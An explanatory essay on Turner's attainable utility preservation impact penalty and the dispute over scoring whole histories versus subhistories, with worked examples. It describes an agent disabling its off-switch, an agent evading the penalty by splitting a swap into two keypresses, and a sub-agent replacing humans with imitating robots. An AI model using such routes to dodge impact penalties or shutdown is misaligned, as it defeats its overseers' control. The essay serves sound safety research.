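# Should an agent's utility depend on its whole history or only on a later part of it?

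## Background: histories, utility functions and Turner's impact penalty

A utility function assigns a number to each way things might go, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe people's choices, and AI researchers use them to describe the goal of an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that acts on its surroundings and reacts to what it senses. Such an agent has direct access only to its own actions and sensor readings, so researchers often define its utility function over sequences of these rather than over states of the world.

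The utility function can take as input the complete sequence, from the moment the agent started, or only a later part of it, such as the next hour. The choice makes no difference for many goals, but it does for others. This difference became a point of dispute in 2018, when the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a method for limiting AI systems' side effects that scores only later parts of the sequence.

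### Actions, observations and histories

A household robot, for example, might have the job of carrying a parcel from the hall to the study. At each time step, the robot performs an action (such as a motor command) and then receives an observation (such as a camera image). A *history* is a sequence of actions and observations in order, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃o₃…. The robot's *whole history* at a given moment is everything it has done and observed since it started. A *subhistory* is a stretch that begins after the robot started and leaves out everything earlier. If the robot started at eight, its actions and observations since noon form a subhistory.

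To plan, the robot needs a predictive model, written p. Given the history so far and a possible next action, the model returns a probability for each observation that might follow. Suppose the study door has stuck twice this morning. Both incidents are in the robot's history, so the model gives a lower probability to the robot seeing an open door after it turns the handle than it would if the door hadn't stuck.

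The utility function is a separate object that takes a history and returns a number, here always between 0 and 1. For the parcel job, it could return 1 if the last camera image shows the parcel on the study desk and 0 otherwise. The robot then uses its model to look for actions with high expected utility.

We can split a history at some moment into the past, g, and the continuation, h, and write the whole history as gh. A *whole-history utility* is a function U that scores gh and may use anything in g. A *subhistory utility* is a function u that scores h alone. The parcel function can be either kind, because its score depends only on the last image, which is in h.

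### Why anyone would measure impact

The robot's shortest route to the study passes close to a table with a vase on it. The parcel function returns 1 whether or not the vase survives, so a robot that maximises it has no reason to go round. The designer could add a term for the vase, but a house holds thousands of things that somebody would mind losing, and nobody can list them all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the general problem in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which presents a later version of the penalty. Designers often write down the wrong reward function (a counterpart of the utility function that assigns a reward at each step), and an agent that optimises it can change its surroundings in large and sometimes irreversible ways.

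An *impact measure* is a rule that assigns a size to an agent's effects, so that a designer can penalise the large ones. The aim is only to keep the harm small if the agent has a bad goal. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alex Turner compared an agent with an incomplete utility function to an overfitted statistical model, which follows its training data so closely that it does badly on anything else. The agent can likewise fit the world so closely to its utility function that the world becomes useless for every other purpose, including those of the people who built the agent.

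Earlier attempts tried to list an agent's effects on the world and penalize them. Turner had already found a difficulty with this. If the agent is penalized for every effect, including what other people do in response to it, it has a reason to stop people from doing things. If it is penalized only for its own effects, it has a reason to get other people to cause them instead. The 2018 post therefore dropped effects and defined impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. An agent that makes one paperclip can still do nearly everything it could do before, whereas an agent that turns the planet into paperclips can't, and would need a very long time to undo the change.

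Under this definition, both increases and decreases in ability count as impact. An agent that spends resources on one goal has fewer left for others. Gathering resources or improving its own algorithms puts it in a better position to achieve almost any goal, which is what worries people about a powerful machine with the wrong goal.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the agent's own ability as a stand-in for humanity's, which would be the natural choice but which the paper sets aside as too complicated. The calculation then requires no knowledge of human values. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said the original idea was that an agent that keeps its ability to do a range of different things could still, in a sense, succeed even if it didn't know the true human goal it was supposed to serve.

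### Attainable utility preservation, step by step

Turner called the proposal *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. It begins with a set of goals. In its most general form, the set contains every computable function that assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. A function is computable if some program could work out its value. Each function must return 0 for the "empty tape", which is what the agent receives from the moment somebody deactivates it, so a deactivated agent can achieve nothing by the standard of any function in the set.

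The *auxiliary goals* are the functions whose attainable values the penalty is meant to keep unchanged. No real system could work through all computable functions, and Turner expected practical versions to use a small selection, perhaps even a random one. The full set matters mainly for the theory, including a theorem that an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue some other goal.

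Next comes *attainable utility*, the expected score an agent could reach from a given point if it did its best for a given function. Let g be the past, a₀ the action the agent takes now, and h = a₀o₀a₁o₁…aₘoₘ the continuation, up to a horizon of m further actions. The attainable utility for u is then

Qᵤ(ga₀) = Σ(o₀) max(a₁) Σ(o₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) [ u(h) · p(o₀ | ga₀) · p(o₁ | ga₀o₀a₁) · … · p(oₘ | ga₀o₀…aₘ) ]

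Here Σ(o₀) is a sum over every possible first observation, and max(a₁) means choosing the best next action after seeing that observation. The calculation alternates between averaging over what the world might do and maximising over what the agent can do, until the horizon. Computer scientists call this an *expectimax*. The product of the p's is the probability of the whole sequence of observations.

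A case with one further choice (m = 1) shows the arithmetic. The robot stands at the study door, and u returns 1 if the last image shows the inside of the study. The robot turns the handle. With probability 0.8 the door opens, and its best next action brings the study into view with probability 0.9. With probability 0.2 the door sticks, and its best next action, a push, does so with probability 0.5. The attainable utility of turning the handle is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. This is an expected value, and the robot has not yet received any utility. Turner compares utility to the number of dollars a person has, and attainable utility to how many more that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

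The penalty for an action compares two attainable utilities for each auxiliary goal, one after the action and one after the *null action*, written ∅, which counts as doing nothing:

Penalty(ga) = Σ(u) 2^(−ℓ(u)) · | Qᵤ(after ∅) − Qᵤ(after a) |

The number ℓ(u) is the length of a program that computes u, so each extra bit halves a goal's weight and the simplest goals get the most weight. If the list of auxiliary goals is short, one can give them equal weights instead. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so a gain in ability is penalized as much as an equal loss.

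Turner did not want an agent to escape the penalty by choosing actions with delayed effects, so the agent compares outcomes at the end of its plan. Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To measure the impact of opening the door, the agent predicts two futures, one in which it does nothing for three steps and one in which it opens the door and then does nothing for two. It computes attainable utilities at the end of each. To measure the impact of walking, it assumes it has opened the door in both futures and varies only whether it then walks. Because some effects fade before the plan is over, *Towards a New Impact Measure* also suggests repeating the calculation immediately after each action and using the larger of the two results as the penalty.

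The agent scales penalties by dividing them by the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. It will not take an action whose scaled penalty exceeds the limit N, a whole number.

The agent ranks its plans by the score for its main goal minus the scaled penalties of all the actions in the plan. Doing nothing has a penalty of 0. Past penalties still count as long as the agent keeps acting. Otherwise, it could press the same mildly harmful button forever, because each press would be treated as the first.

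One of the post's examples shows the effect of the rule about the empty tape. An agent lives on three squares in a row, and its auxiliary goals are to be on the left, middle and right square. It believes with probability 0.95 that a human will try to switch it off, and it can disable the switch. In the 95% of cases where the human tries, disabling the switch raises the attainable value of all three goals from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 0.95. With a unit of 0.5 and a budget of N = 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9. A main goal is worth at most 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. This depends on the agent correctly predicting what the human will do. But an agent that at first thinks shutdown unlikely revises its forecast, and with it the penalty, when it sees the human getting ready.

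### A penalty with two auxiliary goals

In the hall example, the robot now has two auxiliary goals, each with a weight of ½. The first returns 1 if the last image shows flowers standing in the vase, and the second returns 1 if it shows the robot's charging light on. Each route to the study counts as a single action, and the robot computes attainable utilities once it has arrived. All the numbers are invented.

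| | Flowers in the vase | Charging light on | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (∅) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Push past the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Go round the table | 0.95 | 0.76 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.02 |

Pushing past the table probably breaks the vase, which accounts for the fall from 0.95 to 0.15. It also moves the table out of the way of the charging dock, so the robot becomes slightly better at reaching the dock, and this gain adds to the penalty too. If gains offset losses, the gain at the dock would cancel part of the loss from the vase, and the total penalty would be 0.35. Going round the table only uses some battery.

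With a unit of 0.05 and N = 10, the robot divides each penalty by 0.5. Delivering the parcel earns 1 by either route, so the direct route scores 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and the long route scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while standing still scores 0. The robot therefore takes the long route, even though its main goal doesn't involve the vase and nobody told it the vase was valuable. This result depends on one of the auxiliary goals mentioning the vase. Turner guessed that the choice of auxiliary goals would matter less for advanced agents, because most large effects change an agent's power, and power is useful for nearly any goal.

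### What the model receives and what the utility function receives

In the formula for Qᵤ, the past g appears in every p but not in u. The model therefore predicts from the whole history, while the utility function scores only h, the steps from the evaluation point onward, as if the agent had started there.

In the vase example, the robot computes its attainable utilities after the crash. The first auxiliary goal scores only the images that come afterwards, not those of the falling vase. Its attainable value still drops, because the model uses those earlier images to predict that the camera will keep showing shards. So the past can affect an attainable utility only through what the agent expects to observe next. If two pasts lead to the same predictions, every attainable utility is the same after both.

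Turner notes under the definition that scoring from the present step to the horizon "mostly separates attainable utility from what the agent did previously", while the model still uses the full history to make predictions. The motive is probably that a measure of ability should leave out what the agent has already gained, just as an estimate of how much a person could earn next year should leave out last year's earnings. Further on, *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the same restriction to defend the use of all computable functions. Because scoring starts only after the plan ends, the agent's resources and position at that point should determine how well it can do on each function.

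The post applies auxiliary goals to a subhistory, but when the agent ranks its plans, it applies its main utility function to the whole history from step 1. The main function can also be one of the auxiliary goals, as in Turner's example of an agent that may knock over a bucket of paint, and the post even considers using it as the only one. The agent's score then applies the same function to the whole history in one term and to a subhistory in another. This is harmless for the parcel function, which depends only on the last image, but if a function depends on earlier events, the two terms can measure different things.

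Turner's experiments were unlikely to reveal this. They used small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal square without, for example, breaking a vase or running over a dog. Each auxiliary function was defined by a state of the board, so its value depended only on the present board, and adding the past as an input would not change it.

In the comments under the post, two other AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Daniel Filan, objected to the scoring of subhistories. Shah used the example of a goal to do something exactly once, and Filan used a game of Go played online against a friend. Filan concluded that such scores do not track goals in the usual sense, and that AUP therefore can't be described as penalising changes in an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Turner replied that attainable utility is supposed to capture future ability, regardless of what has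 happened so far. They disagreed about whether a utility function used to measure what an agent is able to do should take as its input the whole history gh or only the continuation h.

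## Goals that refer to the agent's own past

Some goals refer to what the agent has already done. If a person wants to have run ten marathons by age fifty, what they should do next year depends on how many they have already run. A utility function that takes only future years as input cannot take that number into account. The first examples in the 2018 dispute were goals of this kind.

Filan began with a more abstract problem. A utility function is usually understood to assign numbers only to complete histories, but the formula for attainable utility applies it to the continuation h. Filan asked where the number for h comes from, or what else the designer would have to specify to fix it. Turner first answered that the calculation finds the best history the agent can construct from its present position. This didn't answer the question, because finding the best continuation requires a score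 for every candidate. Turner then pointed out that a subhistory that begins with an action and ends with an observation is itself a history, so the function already assigns it a value.

### The same function, a different goal

Turner is formally right, because *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts any finite sequence of action-observation pairs as a history, and each utility function assigns a number to every such sequence. If we cut the first hundred pairs from a history of three hundred, the remaining two hundred are also a history. Nothing in the shorter sequence shows that anything came before it, unless the observations include a clock or some other record.

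But the definition doesn't require any relation between u(h) and u(gh). Here u(h) is the score for an agent whose whole history is h. The two values are equal for the parcel function, but if a goal depends on the number or order of the agent's deeds, one can be 1 and the other 0. Turner's answer therefore gives every subhistory a score, but that score can be for a different goal from the one the designer intended.

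There is another way to turn a whole-history utility U into a function of h alone. Fix the past g and define

U_g(h) = U(gh)

The function U_g describes the *remaining goal*, the part of the original goal still to be achieved after g. If the goal is to do five jumping jacks in all and the agent has done three, U_g returns 1 for a continuation with exactly two jumping jacks, whereas Turner's method returns 1 for a continuation with exactly five. The further information Filan asked for is therefore the agent's past.

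### Three goals scored both ways

In the examples below, the agent stays switched on unless stated otherwise, can perform the deed whenever it likes, and has enough time before the horizon. The attainable value is the best score it can reach if it is free to choose every action from the present one onwards. (The Qᵤ in the penalty takes the first of these actions as given, but Filan and Shah argued in terms of what the agent could choose to do next.)

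Filan's example was an agent whose goal is to dance as the first action of its life and then do nothing. Before the agent acts, the attainable value is 1 under both definitions. If it dances at step 1, the value is still 1 under both, but the agent attains it differently. Under the whole-history definition, it does nothing from then on. Under the subhistory definition, the sequence now begins at step 2, so the agent dances again, which would ruin the original goal. If the agent does something other than dance at step 1, the whole-history value is permanently 0, while the subhistory value is 1 because the next action counts as the first.

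Filan thought this was weird. Turner didn't, since an agent with a dance action should always be able to use it. Filan's written version of the function kept only the first half of the goal, returning 1 for any history that starts with a dance. Turner argued that the agent then only has to dance and stay switched on to keep its score of 1, so the function comes to measure whether the agent can avoid deactivation. *Towards a New Impact Measure* singles out a very similar function, which returns 1 whenever the agent has not been deactivated, as a possible auxiliary goal. Turner regarded that function's attainable value as a direct measure of the agent's power.

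Shah's example was the goal of doing some action X exactly once ever. After the agent has done X once, it can still attain a value of 1 under both definitions. The whole-history agent does this by not doing X again, and the subhistory agent by doing X a second time. After two X's, the agent can attain only 0 under the whole-history definition but still 1 under the subhistory definition. Shah concluded that a function of subhistories can't express "exactly once ever". At each evaluation it expresses "exactly once from now on". Naming the time step doesn't help, since Shah tried a function that returns 1 if the first action is X and found that it calls for X at the start of every later subhistory, even when the agent has already done X.

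Getting an auxiliary goal wrong under the subhistory definition makes an AUP agent's penalty too large or too small, but it would not make the agent do X twice. The agent acts on its main goal, which Turner's formula scores over the whole history, and the auxiliary goals matter only through their attainable values.

Turner introduced the jumping jacks example to defend the subhistory definition. Shah then changed the goal to doing exactly five jumping jacks over the entire history of the universe. Shah argued that once the agent has done five, the utility function will output 1 "regardless of policy", so this goal should add nothing to the penalty. AUP instead calculates the value as if the agent had never done a jumping jack, and assigns a value of 1 only if the agent can do five more.

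Shah's remark needs a correction. The agent's actions still matter, because a sixth jumping jack would reduce the utility to 0. Until then, the attainable value stays at 1 because the agent can always stop jumping. The penalty for this goal is therefore zero for every action except the sixth jumping jack, which lowers the whole-history attainable value from 1 to 0, the largest change possible.

| Goal | What has happened so far | Whole-history value | Subhistory value |
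|---|---|---|---|
| Dance first, then do nothing | Nothing yet | 1 | 1 |
| | Danced at step 1 | 1 (keep still) | 1 (dance again, then keep still) |
| | Did something else at step 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Danced, then lost the ability to dance | 1 | 0 |
| Do X exactly once ever | No X yet | 1 | 1 |
| | X once | 1 (refrain) | 1 (do X once more) |
| | X twice | 0 | 1 |
| | X once, then lost the ability to do X | 1 | 0 |
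| Five jumping jacks in all | None yet | 1 | 1 |
| | Three | 1 (two more) | 1 (five more) |
| | Five | 1 (stop) | 1 (five more) |
| | Six | 0 | 1 |
| | Five, then crippled | 1 | 0 |

The whole-history and subhistory values diverge in two situations. If the agent has done something that spoiled the goal, only the whole-history value falls. If it has finished its part and then lost an ability, only the subhistory value falls.

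### What the agent can still do

Turner's defence, that attainable utility should capture future ability, rests on the second situation. Turner asked Shah whether, if you do a lot of jumping jacks and then cripple yourself, your jumping-jack ability should remain high because you have already done quite a few. The whole-history value in the last row of the table does remain high, so an impact measure that relied on it would not register the injury.

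The problem is easier to see when success is uncertain. Suppose each attempt at a jumping jack succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed attempt leaves the agent permanently unable to jump. At the start, the attainable value of "five in all" is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 under both definitions. After three successes, the whole-history value is 0.9² = 0.81, because only two remain, and after five it is 1. The subhistory value stays at 0.59 throughout, and the agent is no better at jumping than it was at the start. The whole-history value rises because it combines what the agent has already achieved with what it can still achieve.

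Suppose the agent considers an unrelated action that would certainly cripple it. Under the subhistory definition, this goal adds 0.59 to the penalty (before weighting) whenever the agent takes that action. Under the whole-history definition, the goal adds 0.59 at the start, 0.81 after three jumping jacks and nothing after five. The subhistory figures are better for AUP, because it uses auxiliary goals to gauge what the agent is able to do, and the injury is the same each time. The whole-history figures are right for an agent that really has the goal of doing five jumping jacks in all, since it loses nothing by being crippled once it has finished.

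A similar problem arises with the off-switch. In Turner's example with three squares, disabling the switch had a penalty of 0.95. Suppose the auxiliary goals are changed from being on each square to having stood on it at some time, and the agent has already visited all three. Under the whole-history definition, all three values are 1 whether or not the agent is later switched off, so disabling the switch has no penalty. The rule that an empty tape scores 0 doesn't help, because a whole history that contains three visits isn't empty. Under the subhistory definition, only later visits count, and a deactivated agent can't make any, so the penalty is again 0.95.

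Shah replied that it still seemed wrong for the calculation to treat the agent as if it had never jumped. Turner then suggested thinking of the agents that maximise the auxiliary goals as alien agents, since it wouldn't make sense for them to take credit for jumping jacks that someone else did. On this picture, a newcomer takes over the agent's body at the moment of evaluation, with its current position and battery charge, and pursues one auxiliary goal from then on. The newcomer also has the agent's memories, because the model still predicts from the whole history, but those memories are of things another agent did.

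This largely persuaded Shah, who still felt some weirdness but said that thinking of alien agents made more sense and that the point was probably not worth dwelling on.

Regarding auxiliary goals as an alien's works less well when one of them is also the agent's main goal. Turner sums up the version where the main goal is the only auxiliary goal as "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". Suppose the main goal is to do exactly five jumping jacks in total, and the agent has done them. It then considers swapping its legs for wheels. Its main utility is 1 either way, so its ability to gain utility is unchanged, but the subhistory value falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty is at its maximum. The penalty protects the agent's ability to do five more jumping jacks, but doing them would bring the total to ten and reduce its main utility to 0. It's hard to regard this goal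 as an alien's, since the agent itself has the goal and did the jumping.

### Whether AUP still preserves "a wide variety of goals"

Shah did not pursue the point, but Filan objected to describing AUP as a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Turner answered that the goal is "I want to do 5 jumping jacks", and that AUP measures the agent's ability to do five jumping jacks. Both are right about the goal they have in mind, because the phrase can mean five in total or five from now on.

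For many goals, the description needs no change. A goal such as having flowers in the vase at the end doesn't mention the agent's earlier actions, so evaluating it only from the present onward makes no difference. The auxiliary goals in the experiments of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli were also of this type. On AXRP, Turner described them as randomly generated reward functions over the state of the environment. Filan, the interviewer, explained the penalty there in terms of the agent's ability to achieve "a wide variety of goals". Filan had objected to that description in 2018, but it is accurate for these goals.

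If utility depends only on a later part of the agent's history, goals that refer to its earlier actions start over at the beginning of that part. "At least once" becomes "at least once more", "never" becomes "never again", and "five in all" becomes "five more". An agent can still be better or worse placed to achieve these goals, but they aren't the ones a designer would have written down.

The full version of AUP, which uses every computable function as an auxiliary goal, also covers goals that refer to the agent's past. For any fixed past g, the remaining goal U_g is a computable function of the continuation, so it is in the auxiliary set. For example, if the goal is exactly five jumping jacks and the agent has done three, the remaining goal is "exactly two". If the agent then damages its legs so that it can't do two more, the attainable value of that function falls. The penalty therefore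 covers the loss of the means to finish almost any goal, including a half-finished one, although the weight may be tiny if the remaining goal takes a long program to describe. A short list of auxiliary goals doesn't guarantee this, since it may not include "exactly two".

Even with the full set, the penalty leaves out the effect of the action itself. It compares the attainable value of the same function after the action and after doing nothing, but if the goal counts that action, taking it changes which function describes the remaining goal. After five jumping jacks, the remaining goal is to do no more. After a sixth, no continuation can succeed, so the remaining goal is a function that always returns 0. AUP never compares the attainable values of these two functions, so the penalty doesn't include the loss of the original goal.

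Suppose a household robot has never opened its owner's letters, and one of its auxiliary goals is never to open one. Under the whole-history definition, opening the first letter lowers this goal's attainable value from 1 to 0, and opening a second changes nothing because the goal has already failed. Under the subhistory definition, neither letter affects the attainable value, since the robot can always refrain from then on. A designer might well want the first breach to count, but the whole-history definition would also count the robot's first touch of the door frame if never touching it were a goal. That touch is just as irreversible, though nobody minds it. To count only the breaches that matter, the designer would have to specify them, and Turner designed AUP so that nobody has to. The subhistory definition still captures the practical consequences of opening a letter. If the model predicts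 that the owner will probably lock the robot in a cupboard for it, the attainable values of many other goals fall.

Filan is therefore right about the description, and it is more accurate to say that AUP penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals *starting now*. For goals about the agent's own deeds, this correction probably does little harm to the method. Turner explained on AXRP that random auxiliary goals work because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to change together. An agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, and one that becomes faster will probably be better at both. Turner also said that in follow-up work, in relatively large environments, a single auxiliary goal generated without information about the task was enough for good performance. If one arbitrary goal is enough, it matters little that "five in all" has become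 "five more", since the new goal tests the agent's abilities at least as well.

Turner tended to answer an odd example by showing that nothing bad would come of it. Shah was wary of this kind of defence, thinking that a measure that fails to capture the concept behind it might well go wrong in some case nobody has thought of. The jumping jacks example is harmless, but it shows that the formula may not match its description.

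Turner's general definition in a follow-up post, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, instead applies u to everything from step 1 to a final step m, and describes u as a rule for grading what the agent has seen so far. Under this definition, "exactly once ever" and "five in all" keep their ordinary meaning, and Filan's objection no longer applies to them. But an agent that has finished its five jumping jacks can then cripple itself without changing the attainable value of that goal.

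Filan's own argument for the rejoinder used a different kind of goal, winning an online game of Go against a particular friend. That goal doesn't count the agent's past actions, but those actions can be the only evidence of who the opponent is.

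## The past as evidence: the Go game argument

A cook who wants to sweeten a cake cares only about what is in the jar now. But sugar and salt look alike, and the cook may know which is in the jar only from having filled it last week. The goal doesn't depend on the past, but the cook needs evidence from the past to tell whether a spoonful from the jar will achieve it. Filan's main argument against scoring subhistories used a goal of this kind.

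### The swapped opponent

In Filan's example, an AI agent's goal is to win a game of the board game Go against "my friend Rohin" (presumably Shah) over the internet. The agent's observations are what appears on the screen, and its actions are moves and other commands. Filan assumes that the utility function returns 1 for a subhistory in which the screens show a valid game ending in the agent's victory, and 0 for any other.

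At the start of the game, the agent spends one action on replacing Rohin with GNU Go, a simple Go-playing program. The change is irreversible, and the screen still shows the name "Rohin". Filan's argument then runs as follows:

1. Winning this game against Rohin is an ordinary goal, so a utility function should be able to express it.
2. AUP applies the utility function only to a subhistory, which here begins after the swap.
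3. Any screens in that subhistory could also have appeared in a game against Rohin, so the function has to give a win over the program the same score as a win over Rohin.
4. After the swap, nothing the agent does can make it beat Rohin in this game.
5. The attainable utility doesn't drop to 0 to reflect this, so the penalty does not register the lost ability.

Filan concluded that if utility functions are to match what people usually mean by goals, the utility of a subhistory must depend on the whole history, because the whole history "tells you more about the state of the world".

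An example with invented numbers shows how far the penalty can go wrong. Suppose the agent has a 0.4 chance of beating Rohin and a chance q of beating the program. If it does nothing for one step, the game against Rohin continues and the attainable value is 0.4 under both definitions. If it makes the swap, the attainable value is 0 under the whole-history definition and q under the subhistory definition. Before weighting, the goal therefore adds 0.4 to the penalty under the whole-history definition and the difference between q and 0.4 under the subhistory definition.

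| Chance of beating the program | Subhistory value, without and with the swap | Subhistory penalty term | Whole-history value, without and with the swap | Whole-history penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |

If the program plays exactly as well as Rohin, the swap adds nothing to the penalty. If the program is weaker and the agent beats it nine times in ten, the subhistory value rises by 0.5, although the agent has lost all chance of achieving the goal. AUP still penalises this swap because it counts gains as well as losses, but an impact measure that penalised only losses would not. In each row, the subhistory term measures how the program's strength compares with Rohin's, not whether the agent can still beat Rohin.

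The error continues after the swap. Resigning the game against an equally strong program would lower the subhistory value from 0.4 to 0, so AUP would penalise the agent for giving up a game that no longer matters to the goal. The whole-history value is 0 whether the agent resigns or plays on.

### Why the alien doesn't help here

Suppose the alien that Turner imagined taking over the agent's body wants to beat Rohin at Go. It doesn't care who made the swap, and it claims no credit for anything that happened earlier. But it still needs to know who is at the other end of the connection, and it would learn that from the agent's memory of the swap.

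A goal of doing five jumping jacks in total is partly about the past, whereas in the Go game the past is only evidence about the present. We can tell these apart by imagining that the agent has a complete description of the world at the moment of evaluation. The description would include who is choosing the opponent's moves, so the agent could forget everything earlier without losing anything relevant to the Go game. But it might not include how many jumping jacks the agent has done, since jumping jacks don't have to leave a trace.

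Turner can answer the jumping jacks example by saying that a measure of present ability *should* ignore the past. That answer doesn't work for the Go game, because there the subhistory value gives the wrong measure of the agent's present ability to beat Rohin.

The agent's predictive model receives the swap command and can use it to predict moves typical of GNU Go, but the utility function scores the resulting screens without that command. In the table row where the chance rises to 0.9, the calculation uses the agent's win rate against a weak program but counts each win as a win over Rohin.

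### Turner's reply: check the opponent

Turner replied that Filan's utility function never required the agent to check whom it was playing, even in the default case, where the agent leaves Rohin in place. It is therefore inconsistent to object that the function doesn't require a check after the swap. If the function gave a high score only after a check, Turner said, the penalty would show the correct difference.

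This works if the agent can make a reliable check after the point of evaluation. Suppose the function returns 1 only if the screens show a win followed by a video call in which Rohin confirms having played and lost the game. If the agent leaves Rohin in place, and Rohin always answers the call, the attainable value is 0.4. If it makes the swap, it may beat the program, but Rohin will not confirm the result, so the value is 0. The penalty term is therefore 0.4, the same as under the whole-history definition, even though the function depends only on what happens after the swap.

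The result depends on f, the probability that the check passes when the program is playing. The subhistory value after the swap is q × f. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the value is 0.09 and the penalty term is 0.31, which is still close to the correct figure. With f = 4/9, the value is 0.4 and the penalty term is 0. Checking the username on the screen gives f = 1, because the display shows "Rohin" whoever is playing.

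Adding a check also changes the goal, because the agent now has to beat Rohin and obtain proof of it within the subhistory. If it breaks its webcam during the game, it can no longer make the video call, so the attainable value falls from 0.4 to 0 even though its chance of beating Rohin hasn't changed. A whole-history function could rely on a call made before the first move and the agent having done nothing to the connection since. A subhistory function can't use that earlier call, so it requires a new check after every point where AUP evaluates the agent's abilities.

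For some goals, the agent can't make a new check without spoiling the goal. The robot from the earlier examples might burn its owner's letter and leave a sealed envelope with a blank sheet in its place. If its goal is for the owner to receive the original letter still sealed, opening the envelope to see what it holds would spoil that goal. But the robot remembers burning the letter, so it already knows the original isn't inside.

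### When the early action spoils the check

Filan answered by changing the example. In the new version, the utility function does depend on the username, but the agent's first action makes the username an unreliable sign of who is playing. The same function would give a low score to the whole history, which contains the swap. Filan claimed that the argument still holds, and thought that another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, was making the same point in a separate argument about AUP.

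The second assumption matters because a function given the whole history may not use it properly. A function that received the swap command but used only the final score and the username would make the same mistake as before. Filan stipulated that the function interprets the command correctly, so it fails to give the right score only because AUP leaves the command out of its input.

Turner could ask for a check that is harder to fool than the username, but a subhistory function can only check for patterns in later actions and observations, and earlier actions could make many such patterns appear when they shouldn't. An agent able to replace Rohin in the game might also be able to put a convincing imitation on the video call. The designer would have to find a check that no earlier action could have compromised, whereas a utility function over the whole history only has to account for whether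 the agent actually compromised the check.

A comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure* described a much more serious swap. In the default action, the agent turns off its observations for an hour. In the alternative, it releases a sub-agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. If the imitation is good enough, the agent's later observations are the same in both cases. Every function of those observations then has the same value in both cases, so adding auxiliary goals doesn't help, even if the set of goals contains every computable function.

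### The missing step

Turner's last answer to Filan was that the example involved "a separate issue". The calculation of attainable utility left out the step at which it should have begun, and Turner had been undecided about this. Turner expected to fix the problem soon and expected the fix to resolve the Go example too.

This would explain why Filan described the function as scoring subhistories that start with the agent's next observation. If a subhistory instead starts with the action being evaluated, it contains the swap command. A utility function could then return 0 for any subhistory with that command, so the attainable value after the swap would be 0 and the penalty term would be 0.4.

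In August 2026, *Towards a New Impact Measure* had no Go example and no note of an edit. But in its formula, the scored part of the history starts with the action whose attainable utility is being computed, so Turner probably made the change without noting it.

The change helps only if scoring begins no later than the swap. The post's main penalty starts scoring only at the end of the agent's plan. If the plan has three steps and the swap is the first, both of the futures that AUP compares end with a null action at the third step, and scoring starts there, so the swap command is again left out. The post also suggests an additional penalty that starts scoring at the action itself, which would include the command. An agent that uses the larger of the two penalties would therefore be penalised for Filan's swap, provided the utility function detects the command.

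The agent could still get around this by making the swap in two steps. Suppose it types the command, and the computer prompts it to confirm by pressing Y. Typing the command incurs no penalty because the agent can still decline and play Rohin, which keeps the attainable value at 0.4. When AUP evaluates the second step, the scored stretch begins with the agent pressing Y, so the function doesn't receive the prompt that came before. If the program is as strong as Rohin, the attainable value is 0.4 with or without the keypress, and the whole swap has a penalty of 0 for this goal. A designer could make the function return 0 whenever a stretch begins with an unexplained Y, but it would then also return 0 after the agent had confirmed something harmless.

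Under the whole-history definition, pressing Y lowers the attainable value from 0.4 to 0, because the function receives the question as well as the answer. Including one more step therefore deals with the example as Filan gave it, but doesn't answer the general argument that what an action does can depend on what came before it.

### From the world to the history

Turner had earlier objected that critics seemed to be thinking of utility "as being over the actual history of the universe", whereas AUP defines it only over actions and observations. That is a fair description of the formalism. But Filan's goal concerns who loses the game, which is a fact about the world, and the agent has only its actions and observations to go on. There is a standard way to connect goals about the world to actions and observations.

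Let W be the way the world actually is and turns out, including who chooses the opponent's moves, and let V be a function that scores it. In the Go example, V(W) is 1 if the agent beats Rohin and 0 otherwise. The agent can't observe W directly, but its whole history gives it probabilities for what W might be. The corresponding whole-history utility is

U(gh) = E[V(W) | gh]

The right-hand side is the *conditional expectation* of V given gh. This is the average score across every way the world might be, with each weighted by the probability that the agent should assign to it after the history gh.

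Replacing V with U doesn't change which plans are best. A plan can lead to different histories, and the probability-weighted average of U over them equals the plan's expected V. An agent that maximises expected U therefore achieves the highest expected V that its information allows. In a comment on the 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, John Wentworth similarly described the general form of a utility maximiser as something that maximises the expected value of a function of variables in its model of the world.

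A subhistory utility u can do the same job only if, for every continuation h,

E[V(W) | gh] = u(h), whatever g was

In other words, once we know h, learning g must not change the expected score. The Go game violates this. In one continuation h, the screens show a win over "Rohin". If g contains no swap and the agent is certain that Rohin is playing, the expected score is 1. If g contains the swap, the expected score is 0. Since u(h) is a single number, it can't equal both.

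A subhistory function could at best estimate the score from h and general background knowledge. Suppose a program is really playing in 2% of games under a friend's name. Without other evidence, the function should give a win a score of 0.98. The opponent's moves might lower this, because programs and people play differently. But to bring the score below 0.05, the moves would have to be more than 900 times as likely to come from the program as from Rohin. An agent that remembers making the swap doesn't need to infer the opponent's identity from the moves.

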